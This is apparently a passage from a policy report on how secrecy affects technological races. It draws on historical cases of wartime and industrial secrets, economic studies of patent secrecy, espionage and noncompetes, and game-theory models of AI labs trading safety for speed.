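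Critics thought the Smyth Report gave away far too much. Groves regarded the advanced technical details as the real secrets, but the critics thought a rival would save more time by learning the general outline of what had worked. Gordin concludes that the critics were more right than wrong. Anyone could read the report, whereas Soviet intelligence showed its stolen papers to very few scientists. The Soviets used the report as a guide to the methods of separating uranium, a list of problems they would have to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers.

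The outline is most useful when a rival is deciding which methods to try. After that, the rival needs details, and Soviet spies supplied many that the report left out. OpenAI revealed a similar outline when it launched o1, and that was enough for DeepSeek to preview its own reasoning model ten weeks later.

Keeping a single detail secret can matter a lot. German physicists mismeasured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, so they gave up on using graphite, a form of carbon, in their reactors. American scientists got the right figure and, largely at Szilard's urging, did not publish it. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* suggests that German research would probably have gone much better with the correct number. This secret lasted because the Germans thought they already had the answer. When scientists know that a question is open, several groups may answer it at about the same time. Within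 weeks of one another in the spring of 1939, groups in three countries independently measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases.

### Secrets that lasted decades and one that lasted days

During the Second World War, British and American code-breakers read large numbers of German and Japanese messages. Bletchley Park, the main British centre, had around 9,000 staff at its peak, but the British public heard almost nothing about it until 1974. Most of the staff saw only a small part of the work, and they could go to prison for talking about it. Commanders often disguised the source of their information. Before attacking a convoy, they might send a plane over it so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. The Germans also trusted their coding machines too much to look hard at whether their codes had been broken.

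These secrets did not last nearly as long against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed decoded messages to Moscow during the war. The American government did not officially reveal Venona, its project to decode the Soviet cables that exposed Fuchs, until 1995, but Soviet agents in American and British intelligence had told Moscow about it by 1949.

An invention at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ is closer to an algorithmic insight. Between 1970 and 1973, two of its staff, James Ellis and Clifford Cocks, worked out how people could exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ's staff kept this secret until 1997, but the agency had the invention to itself for only about six years. Two researchers at Stanford published the basic idea in 1976, and three at MIT published a practical method much like Cocks's in 1977.

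Another idea stayed secret for longer. In 1974 researchers at IBM found a powerful way of attacking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Two Israeli academics published the same method only in about 1990. Few people outside governments studied codes in the 1970s, so independent discovery could take a long time. Thousands of well-funded researchers now work on AI, so companies should expect their insights to stay secret for about as long as the GCHQ invention did, or less.

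The cavity magnetron shows how quickly a country can lose a secret by using it. This British device made powerful, precise radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. The Royal Air Force first used it to guide bombers over Germany at the end of January 1943. Three nights later the Germans shot down one of the bombers near Rotterdam and recovered the radar. British officials had argued about this risk beforehand, because the magnetron was a solid block of copper and hard to destroy in a crash. Within about a year the Germans had receivers that could detect the radar. They might have learned the principle earlier from a Russian journal, where two Soviet engineers described a similar device in 1940.

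The British could have kept the magnetron safe by leaving it on the ground, but then it would not have helped their bombers. An AI company faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to sell access to a model that rivals can study and distill.

### Waymo and Uber

The best-known industrial case in AI concerns self-driving cars. In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving project, downloaded about 14,000 confidential files. He left the next month and founded a company that Uber bought in August 2016. Google's project, by then called Waymo, became more suspicious when a supplier mistakenly copied it into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. Waymo sued in February 2017.

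The companies settled a year later, during the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use its confidential information, but did not admit having used it. In 2019 Uber disclosed that an independent expert had found problems with some functions of its self-driving software, which might force it to redesign them or pay for a licence. In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document, an internal record of the project's goals and difficulties. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

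Any advantage Uber may have gained did not last. It gave up developing its own self-driving cars and transferred the business to another company at the end of 2020. As in Linwei Ding's case, Google found important evidence by chance and took about a year to find it.

### Do governments keep secrets better than companies?

Most contributors to the 2019 LessWrong discussion thought governments were better than companies at keeping secrets, mainly because governments can investigate and imprison people, though the contributor who argued this at most length was no more than 80 per cent confident. Another argument was that governments care about many secrets with no commercial value, and have developed most of the powerful technologies that anyone has wanted to keep secret. That explains why most famous secrets belong to governments, but it doesn't show that governments are better at keeping them.

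Governments can punish people more harshly than companies can. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, an American who gave defence secrets to an enemy in wartime could face death, as Galison notes in *Secrecy in Three Acts* (2010). But the threat did not stop Fuchs and Hall, who spied mainly because they believed in communism or wanted to prevent an American monopoly. American officials never prosecuted Hall, because they would have had to reveal that they were reading Soviet cables.

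Companies can also benefit from the criminal law when they have evidence of theft, as the Levandowski and Ding cases show, but the penalties are usually much lower. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that money is therefore likely to motivate more spies at AI companies than it did in the Manhattan Project.

A fair comparison would need secrets of similar value, targeted by similar attackers. Governments may lose important secrets because other governments try so hard to steal them, while a company may keep a recipe for decades because no intelligence service wants it. The known cases are also a misleading sample, because people write about spectacular thefts and impressive feats of secrecy but can't write about thefts that nobody has discovered. Someone listing well-kept secrets in 1948 could easily have included the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet spies had already stolen.

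These few cases suggest that governments are good at keeping secrets from their own citizens and from enemies who aren't looking in the right place. They are much weaker evidence that a government would protect an AI model from another powerful state better than a company would, so 80 per cent confidence in that claim is too high.

The bomb also differs from AI in what a thief needs besides the secret. The Soviet Union took four years to use the stolen design because it first had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A thief with enough chips could use stolen weights at once, and a stolen training method perhaps within months. If chips are scarce, the most valuable methods to steal would be those that work with fewer or worse chips, as the plutonium design was especially valuable to a country short of good ore.

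## What economists have measured about secrecy and innovation

Economists cannot rerun the Manhattan Project without compartments to see whether the bomb would have come sooner. The closest they can get is a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some firms but not for other, similar firms. Suppose one American state passes a law on secrecy and its neighbour does not. Patents in the first state rise from 1,000 a year to 1,050, while patents in the neighbour rise by 20 per cent, from 500 to 600. If patents in the first state would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the neighbour's, they would have reached 1,200, so the law reduced them by about an eighth. The weak point of every study of this kind is its assumption about what would have happened without the change.

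Secrecy can affect the speed of the lab that keeps the secret, the speed of its rivals, and the progress of the whole field. These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose two AI labs would reach some ability in 12 and 15 months if they shared their methods, but in 13 and 19 months if they kept them secret. Secrecy would slow both labs and delay the first success by a month, but it would also double the first lab's lead from three months to six.

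### Inventions locked away in wartime

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to withhold both the patent and publication for inventions that might help an enemy. The office ordered about 11,200 applicants to keep their inventions secret. They could not appeal the orders, and faced up to two years in prison if they broke them. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half of all applications in the most affected fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

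Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass cancellation as a natural experiment. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 was secret for only a few months. Gross measured how much later work built on each invention by counting citations, the references to earlier patents that officials recorded when examining new ones.

The officials had picked out the important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing them with public ones would have been misleading. Patents with secrecy orders eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year. Gross therefore compared each secret patent with public ones from the same field and year, and checked whether the difference changed between 1940 and 1945. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from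 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited at all than those from 1940. Applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern.

Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, found no effect among firms with research contracts or in the full sample. An effect that appears in only one group deserves some suspicion, but this one has a plausible explanation, which is that contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with one another. Gross notes that the oil industry had general permits for exchanging information and that synthetic rubber producers had a similar pool. Secrecy may do much less damage when the people best able to use an idea can still discuss it, as Oppenheimer's scientists could at Los Alamos.

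The loss seems to have been temporary. Inventions kept secret for less time were cited more by patents filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Inventors apparently missed some years of follow-up work but did not lose the ideas for good. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, the 1951 law that continued the policy in peacetime. They also found much less follow-up work on secret inventions, but in their study the shortfall continued after the orders ended.

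Firms that had a larger share of their patent applications in a field ordered secret were also more likely to have stopped patenting there after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont suggest that the orders also kept products off the market. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

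The study's weakest assumption is that officials applied the same standard throughout the war. They ordered secrecy for about 25 per cent of the applications they considered in 1941 and about 40 per cent in 1945. If they became less selective, the later secret inventions would have been less important on average, and Gross's estimate would be too low. If the examiners who passed applications to them became more selective, the estimate could be too high. Gross found no sign that the quality of secret patents changed, judging by features such as their length. Another limitation is that citation records begin only in 1947 and so miss some early follow-up work, but Gross got similar results by tracking new technical words in the titles of later patents.

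Gross also tracked new words to test whether the policy had kept the inventions secret. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became much more common in books and other patents as soon as the orders ended in 1945. This suggests that sensitive material had stayed out of public view.

This doesn't show that the material had stayed out of enemy or Soviet hands, because governments don't usually publish books about the secrets they steal. By the time the orders ended, the Germans had long since captured a British radar set, and the Soviets had the design of the plutonium bomb.

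### Earlier publication

Until 2000, American applicants could keep an invention secret until the Patent Office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A new law then required the office to publish most applications after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, arguing that it would harm inventors and lead to fewer inventions.

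Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this with 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a European "twin" covering the same invention. Since 1977, the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months, so the new law did not affect the twins. Any difference in quality between inventions affected both versions equally. The law changed the American publication date by about two years on average according to the draft, and by about a year and a half according to the final version.

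After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7 per cent more citations in the ten years after publication, relative to their European counterparts. They also received their first few citations 25 to 29 per cent sooner. Some of this speed-up was inevitable, since other applicants and examiners can't cite a document until they can see it.

The evidence also suggests less duplication. Very similar patents became less similar to each other, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues think inventors were learning earlier that someone else had already made the same invention, and were changing course. Patents on related but more distant inventions became more alike, as one would expect if inventors were borrowing more from neighbouring fields.

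The laureates' fears did not come true, at least on average. The new rules sped up publication most for firms in fields where patents had taken longest to appear. When the rules sped up publication by about 16 months more for one firm than for another, the first firm increased its research spending by about 4 per cent more. The rate of American patenting also rose, by an estimated 6.2 per cent.

The study depends on the assumption that publication in Europe did not fully inform American inventors, since otherwise publishing the American version would have told them nothing new. Hegde and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the effect was larger for inventions with a twin in Japan, where the publication was in Japanese, and smallest for those already in an international collection that patent offices share. Still, the study measures the benefit of making public information easier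 to find. Revealing something that had been secret everywhere could have a larger effect.

The law also compensated inventors for disclosure by letting them claim royalties, once their patent was granted, from anyone who had used the invention since its publication. Applicants who sought no foreign patents could opt out of early publication, and only about 8 per cent did. An AI company that describes a training method in a paper gets no such right to royalties, so its rivals can use the method for free.

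### What East Germany gained from spying

During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, tried to steal that technology. The Stasi's index of the material it received survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. The index lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants supplied between 1970 and 1989, each with the date, the source's code name and keywords describing the contents.

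In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the keywords to work out which industries each item could have helped. They then measured how far each industry caught up with its West German counterpart in total factor productivity (how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment), and compared industries that received a lot of stolen information with those that received little.

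Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An East German industry that was half as productive as its Western counterpart would have been about 43 per cent as productive without spying. Over two decades, spying added roughly 0.7 per cent a year to East Germany's relative productivity. This was a worthwhile gain for a ministry department with about 260 full-time staff, but it came nowhere near closing the gap. In their 2017 draft, they put West Germany's advantage in electronics at 416 per cent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562 per cent without the spying.

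Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, so the number of stolen files is a poor measure of what a thief gained. Industries already close to the West German level benefited most, perhaps because their engineers could understand and use what the spies sent.

Spying also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information produced fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued from Stasi files that the effort ultimately failed because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying damaged research but find that productivity still rose overall. The two views are compatible if stealing helped East Germany copy existing technology but made it less able to develop new technology.

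The study's weakest assumption is that the spies did not concentrate on industries that were going to catch up anyway. If the government sent its best spies and engineers to the same industry, the estimate of the spies' effect could include the engineers' work. To reduce this risk, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, whom the Stasi could not have recruited to suit later priorities. They also looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger estimates than the original. The first check is not perfect, though, because an industry that the government favoured in 1970 may have stayed in favour for years.

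The spying had no detectable effect on productivity growth in West Germany, but East and West German firms seldom competed for the same customers. Theft could do more harm to an American AI company, because a Chinese competitor can use a stolen method to take its customers.

### Laws that stop staff from joining rivals

Many American employers have staff sign noncompete agreements, which forbid them to join or start a competing firm for some time after leaving. Unlike a ban on copying files, these agreements can protect tacit knowledge. How easily employers can enforce them depends on state law, and about nine in ten changes in enforceability between 1991 and 2014 came from court decisions in individual disputes.

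Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, compared states where noncompete law changed with 11 states where it did not. When an average-sized change made noncompetes easier to enforce, the state's citation-weighted patent count fell by 16 to 18 per cent over the next ten years. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, measured the legal changes differently and found that patenting fell by 13 per cent.

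Supporters of noncompetes argue that firms invest more in research when staff can't take the results to a rival, and Johnson and colleagues found that they do. After an average-sized tightening of noncompete rules, listed companies increased research spending relative to their size by about 10 per cent, but they produced about 27 per cent fewer patents. Companies were learning less from one another. Inventors moved between firms less often, fewer new businesses started, and the fall in patents was twice as large for inventions that drew on other American firms' work.

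Johnson and colleagues compared whole fields of technology to check whether the work had simply moved to states with looser laws, leaving the national total unchanged. They found that patenting fell more in fields concentrated in states that had tightened the law. They estimate that if every state had made an average-sized change, patenting in a typical field would have fallen by 23 per cent.

The study's main weakness is that it uses patents to measure innovation. Noncompetes help protect secrets, so firms that can enforce them may patent less without inventing less. Johnson and colleagues cite a study by Kang and Lee, which found that companies in California switched between patents and secrecy after a legal change. But Johnson and colleagues found a large fall in patenting even in drugs and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything because rivals can easily copy a product,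 though that estimate was less precise. They also found that companies became hardly more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports.

Changes in trade-secret law could also have skewed the results. Some American courts can stop an employee from taking a new job, even without a noncompete, if they find that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Most states have adopted a standard law that strengthens protection for trade secrets. When Johnson and colleagues accounted for both, their estimates barely changed.

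### Whose speed the studies measured

Each study has something to say about at least two of the three effects of secrecy.

| Study | Firms with secrets to keep | Others who could use the knowledge | Progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross: wartime secrecy orders | Small firms and those without war contracts more often left the field | Fewer follow-up inventions for a few years | Unclear |
| Hegde and colleagues: earlier publication | Research spending rose | More and faster follow-up work, less duplication | Patenting rose |
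| Glitz and Meyersson: East German spying | No detectable harm to productivity | Productivity rose, but own research fell | Not measured |
| Johnson and colleagues: noncompetes | Research spending rose, but patents fell | Less knowledge moved between firms | Patenting fell |

The evidence is most consistent for the second effect. All four studies suggest that people make more use of others' knowledge when they can get it, whether by reading it, stealing it or hiring someone who has it. The studies of publication and noncompetes also suggest that freer movement of knowledge increases innovation overall. It is much less certain that wartime secrecy reduced innovation overall. Gross notes that the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war, and that about 85 per cent of patents from the period eventually received a citation.

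The findings on how secrecy affects the firm that keeps the secrets are the hardest to apply to a single AI company. Changes in publication and noncompete law affected many firms at once, so when a firm could hide more from its rivals, it could also learn less from them. A company that becomes secretive on its own can still read its rivals' papers and hire their staff. Secrecy could therefore benefit that company even if the whole industry would innovate more without secrecy. Gross points out that some firms may also benefit when everyone has to be secretive, because an established company can keep earning money from its old inventions while its competitors struggle to catch up.

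None of the studies measured a lead in months. A 16 per cent fall in patents doesn't mean that a field takes 16 per cent longer to reach its next breakthrough, since the missing patents may have been minor or may have come close together. The studies also didn't look at secrecy between teams inside one company. The noncompete estimate is close to the one-fifth slowdown used earlier to illustrate the effect of strict security, but it can't support that figure, because noncompetes keep people from taking ideas to other firms, not from discussing them with colleagues as compartments do.

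### How much of this applies to AI

AI ideas spread and go out of date much faster than most inventions in these studies. If OpenAI had applied for an American patent on a new method when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the 18-month rule would have made the application public in February 2027, ten months after GPT-5.5 came out. Rivals usually match a leading model's test scores within about three to eight months, so they would have caught up with GPT-5 before they could read the application.

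Publication after 18 months had an effect in the patent study, even though Mansfield had found in 1985 that rivals generally learned the details of new products within about a year. Close competitors may hear about an invention sooner than people in neighbouring fields. Publishing old AI methods could likewise help university researchers and small companies without telling the front-runner's main rivals much they don't already know.

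It is less clear how much a short period of secrecy harms innovation in a fast field. Six months would have been a minor delay for a wartime chemist, but it is most of the time between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the harm depends on how many product generations pass before others learn an idea, six months of secrecy in AI could do as much damage as several years did in the 1940s.

A few companies also do most of the work on frontier models. In the wartime study, secrecy most hurt small firms with few alternatives. A large AI company has many projects and many researchers who can share ideas internally, so secrecy would probably hurt it less. But averages over thousands of firms are a poor guide to an industry in which one company's decision can matter more than all the others' combined.

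Gross found that secrecy mainly affected whether an invention received its first one or two citations. It had no detectable effect on whether the invention became heavily cited. Perhaps the best ideas spread despite secrecy, or perhaps there were too few of them to show an effect. AI progress may depend heavily on a few ideas as important as the transformer, and a study of ordinary patents can't show what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret.

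Few organisations have enough computing power to use a method for training a model on 100,000 chips. When a company publishes such a method, only those few rivals benefit immediately, so the company may lose more of its lead and the field may gain less than the patent studies suggest. This matches the East German finding that the industries closest to the frontier gained most from stolen information. Publishing a method that saves computing may have the opposite effect, because it lets more people take part.

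Noncompetes have little direct relevance to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in California, where courts have refused to enforce such agreements since the nineteenth century. Johnson and colleagues left California out of their main estimates because its patenting grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state offered a fair comparison. The result was no weaker when they included California and two other states they had left out. The study is more useful as a warning that any new rule stopping AI researchers from changing jobs could make each company's secrets safer but leave all of them with fewer new ideas.

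A natural experiment in AI would be better evidence. If a company released a backlog of secret methods on a single day, some a month old and others two years old, researchers could repeat Gross's comparison. They could see how many of the methods rivals already had, how quickly others adopted the rest, and whether the older ones had lost their value. Comparing the topics a company publishes on with those it keeps secret would not be enough, because the company presumably hides the ideas it considers most promising, as the wartime officials did.

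## Models of races in which rivals hide or share their progress

Few companies build frontier models, so each one's best choice depends on what it thinks the others are doing. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A modeller writes down what each rival wants, knows and can choose, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no rival could do better by changing only its own choice. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so the main question is how well the assumptions fit AI companies.

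A lab can hide how far it has got, which experiments failed or how its methods work. Hiding each of these has different effects.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

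A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team's skill can be at most µ, and a higher µ makes skill matter more compared with dropping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which outweighs any difference in skill if µ is 0.5 but seldom decides the race if µ is 10.

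Two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. In the first case, neither team knows any capability, even its own, so each thinks it has an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it also adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by the same half point. Lowering safety therefore brings no net gain, so both teams choose complete safety, and the stronger team wins without any risk of disaster.

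If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of half its capability. A weak team has less reason to take precautions because it seldom wins, and so seldom suffers from having skipped them. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker 0.4. The stronger team still wins, by 0.6 to 0.4, but with a 40 per cent risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one is willing to drop all its precautions, which would raise its score to 0.8. The stronger team wins ties, so it only has to match that score, which it does by cutting its own safety to 0.4 (1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8). The risk of disaster for the same two teams has now risen from zero to 40 and then 60 per cent, only because they learned more about each other.

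Such knowledge can also help. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, a leader who knew of the gap could afford complete safety, whereas one who knew only its own capability would accept a 5 per cent risk. To get the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues average over every possible pair of capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
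|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Public knowledge is riskier at high µ because close races are more common than races between two weak teams. When each team knows only its own capability, a very risky winner must be a weak team that beat an even weaker one. The chance that both teams are in the bottom tenth of the capability range is 1 per cent. The chance that their capabilities are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19 per cent, and if the teams know they are that close, both will take fewer safety precautions.

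The result depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when everything is public. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams, a µ of 2 and full enmity, the risk is 60 per cent even if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67 per cent in the other two cases.

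The race is safest in every case when no company knows how far anyone has got, including itself. AI companies can no longer be this ignorant, because they constantly test their own models and can try their rivals' products. What remains to be chosen is whether they know roughly or exactly how close a rival is. On this model, a spy who brought back only a rival's unpublished test scores could make a close race more dangerous without stealing any method.

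### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the side with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the side with the lower score win by luck. It keeps capability, safety and enmity but adds a number *m*, called decisiveness. If two states' scores differ by *d*, the state with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, that probability approaches 1, the value assumed in the earlier model.

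Cutting corners on safety is less worthwhile when luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner. In an evenly matched race, a state that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent if *m* is 10, but only to 55 per cent if *m* is 2, when luck matters more. Few governments would accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster to raise their chance of winning by five percentage points.

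Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races between two hostile states, with enmity set at 0.9. Public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above about 6, in line with the earlier result, but safer when it was below 6. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states, which gamble because they suspect they are behind, and sometimes win by luck. When capabilities are public, a state that is hopelessly behind can see this and stop racing, and closely matched states gain little from cutting corners as long as luck matters. Races in which neither state knew any capabilities, even its own, were still at least as safe as races in which each knew only its own.

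Whether AI labs should show one another their progress therefore depends partly on how predictable research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise as researchers learn what works. AI research is probably a mix, since training a larger version of a known model is fairly predictable but looking for a new training method is not.

They illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the model only up to that point, because the United States kept building for years after it knew it was ahead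 and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests do harm as well, both sides took fewer precautions, because a side's own precautions did less to protect it. That version may fit AI better, since a company in second place also trains and tests dangerous systems.

### Warning the public and tipping off a rival

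In these models, someone other than the rivals decides what the rivals know. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), the decision belongs to a lab that has proof its model can do something dangerous. The lab can publish a warning, so that others can prepare, or stay silent. The warning proves only the danger, but advanced labs find such dangers more often, so a competitor who hears it also learns that the lab may be ahead, and may speed up. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, which OpenAI's chief executive called "fear-based marketing". The announcement alerted defenders to a danger and also showed competitors what Anthropic could build.

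Suppose that 60 per cent of labs that find a danger are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the lab giving the warning is advanced. A lab gains 2 from a warning and loses between 0 and 10 by preparing it, depending on the case. If a rival speeds up, an ordinary lab loses 1 and an advanced lab loses 2, because the advanced lab has a bigger lead to lose.

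If rivals speed up after half of all warnings, an ordinary lab expects to lose 0.5 by warning and an advanced lab 1. The ordinary lab therefore warns whenever preparation costs less than 1.5, which happens 15 per cent of the time, and the advanced lab whenever it costs less than 1, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Half of the warnings then come from advanced labs, so rivals are indifferent about speeding up, and nobody has a reason to change strategy.

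If a government rewards warnings, so that each is worth 3 instead of 2, labs issue 50% more of them. But rivals now speed up after three-quarters of warnings, so they speed up more than twice as often as before. An official who counted only the warnings would miss this and think the policy had worked.

Ding finds that a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem helps, because some advanced labs use it instead of warning publicly, and rivals then react to fewer of the public warnings. Public warnings are still worthwhile when a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, because it will then warn only if the warning reduces the risk by more than the rival's speeding up adds.

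### Repeating failures that a rival has kept quiet

Labs also hide what didn't work. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two drug companies pursuing a line of research that could be valuable but may be a dead end. Each can switch to a safer project with a smaller reward. A company that discovers the research is a dead end switches without telling anyone, because an informed rival would follow it and compete for the smaller reward. The rival therefore keeps spending money on research that cannot work.

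Silence also leads companies to give up on good ideas. A company that hears nothing from its competitor can't tell whether the competitor is still looking or has found a dead end and moved on. Akcigit and Liu calculate an example using rough figures from the drug industry, in which both companies start out believing that the risky line of research has a 17 per cent chance of success. After 36 months without news, the weaker company puts the chance at about 6 per cent and switches away from that line, even though it may still be good.

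In this example the two companies spend 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared their results. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million. Secrecy reduces the total value of the research by about 12 per cent, nearly all of it because the companies repeat each other's failures. These figures come from a simulated industry, so they are much weaker evidence about the size of the loss than the patent studies.

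The loss is almost as large when the safer project is worth only one dollar. A company in the model would hide information worth almost $20 million to its industry to protect that dollar, because it gains nothing by sharing. Real researchers have reasons to share, since they want recognition and hope for help in return. The model therefore probably exaggerates secrecy about failures when the safer project is worth little, though it may be about right when two AI labs are competing for billions.

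Akcigit and Liu propose that an intermediary collect payments from the companies and pass them to whoever first reports a dead end. When the safer project is worth $1 million, payments of about $500,000 to one company and $200,000 to the other would be enough to recover the whole loss of nearly $20 million. The scheme works only if a company can prove it found a dead end. That would often be difficult in AI, where an experiment may fail because the idea is bad or because someone chose the wrong settings.

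A lab's record of failed experiments may therefore be a valuable thing to steal.

### Waiting longer when rivals can't see

Hiding progress has a different effect from hiding failure. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions improve in random steps. Each firm chooses when to stop improving its invention and patent it, and the first to patent has an advantage.

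Suppose a firm has an invention worth 10 today that will be worth 15 in a year, but it will get nothing if its rival patents first. If the firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will do so within the year, waiting is worth 13.5 on average, so it waits. If it can see that the rival has nearly finished and puts the chance at 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 7.5, so it patents now. The rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to patent even sooner. When progress is public, each firm's fear of losing makes the other patent sooner, until both settle for minor inventions. Firms that can hide their progress wait longer on average and patent better inventions, though over time each becomes more worried that the other is about to finish, and so will settle for less.

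Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy delays the publication of inventions. They suggest that growing industrial espionage may help explain why American firms began to patent much more from the mid-1980s, though they acknowledge that changes in patent law probably contributed.

Their model contains no accidents, but the same reasoning applies to the testing a lab does before a release. A lab that sees a rival about to launch has a reason to cut testing short, as the leading team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when the race is close. If labs do this, regular leaks about launch dates could do some harm even if no technical secret got out.

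### Sharing the methods themselves

Bostrom asks what happens when developers share the technology as well as news of their progress. He argues in words, without a mathematical model, and his answer depends on the time horizon.

In the short run, sharing existing code and techniques lets more people use them at almost no extra cost. Over a period long enough for new research, sharing reduces duplicated work but may also make inventions less profitable. Bostrom thinks a single lab choosing to be open is more likely to speed up the field than a rule requiring every lab to be open, because when only one lab is open, the others can still profit from their secrets. Being open also helps a lab attract talented researchers, who like to work where they can publish.

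His main concern is the final stage before someone builds an AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same methods and code, rivals differ mostly in computing power and data. With rivals so close behind, the leader can't take the six-month pause in his example without losing its lead. Nor can it use a safety measure that makes its AI worse, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower. On the other hand, a small group is then less likely to control the technology and keep its benefits.

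How to weigh these effects depends partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today may want advanced AI sooner, in case it can extend their lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about a few years' delay.

Bostrom's conclusions also vary with what a lab shares:

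| What the lab shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and source code | Faster spread, less duplication | A closer race, with no time to pause | Good in the near term, plausibly harmful near the end |
| Safety techniques | Others can use and improve them | May reveal other secrets | Good if little else leaks out |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
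| Goals, plans and governance | Builds trust between rivals | Few | Generally good |

A lab could publish its research now and stop publishing as the final stage approaches, since rivals would eventually have learned most of the early results anyway. But if it can stop whenever it likes, others have little reason to trust its promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

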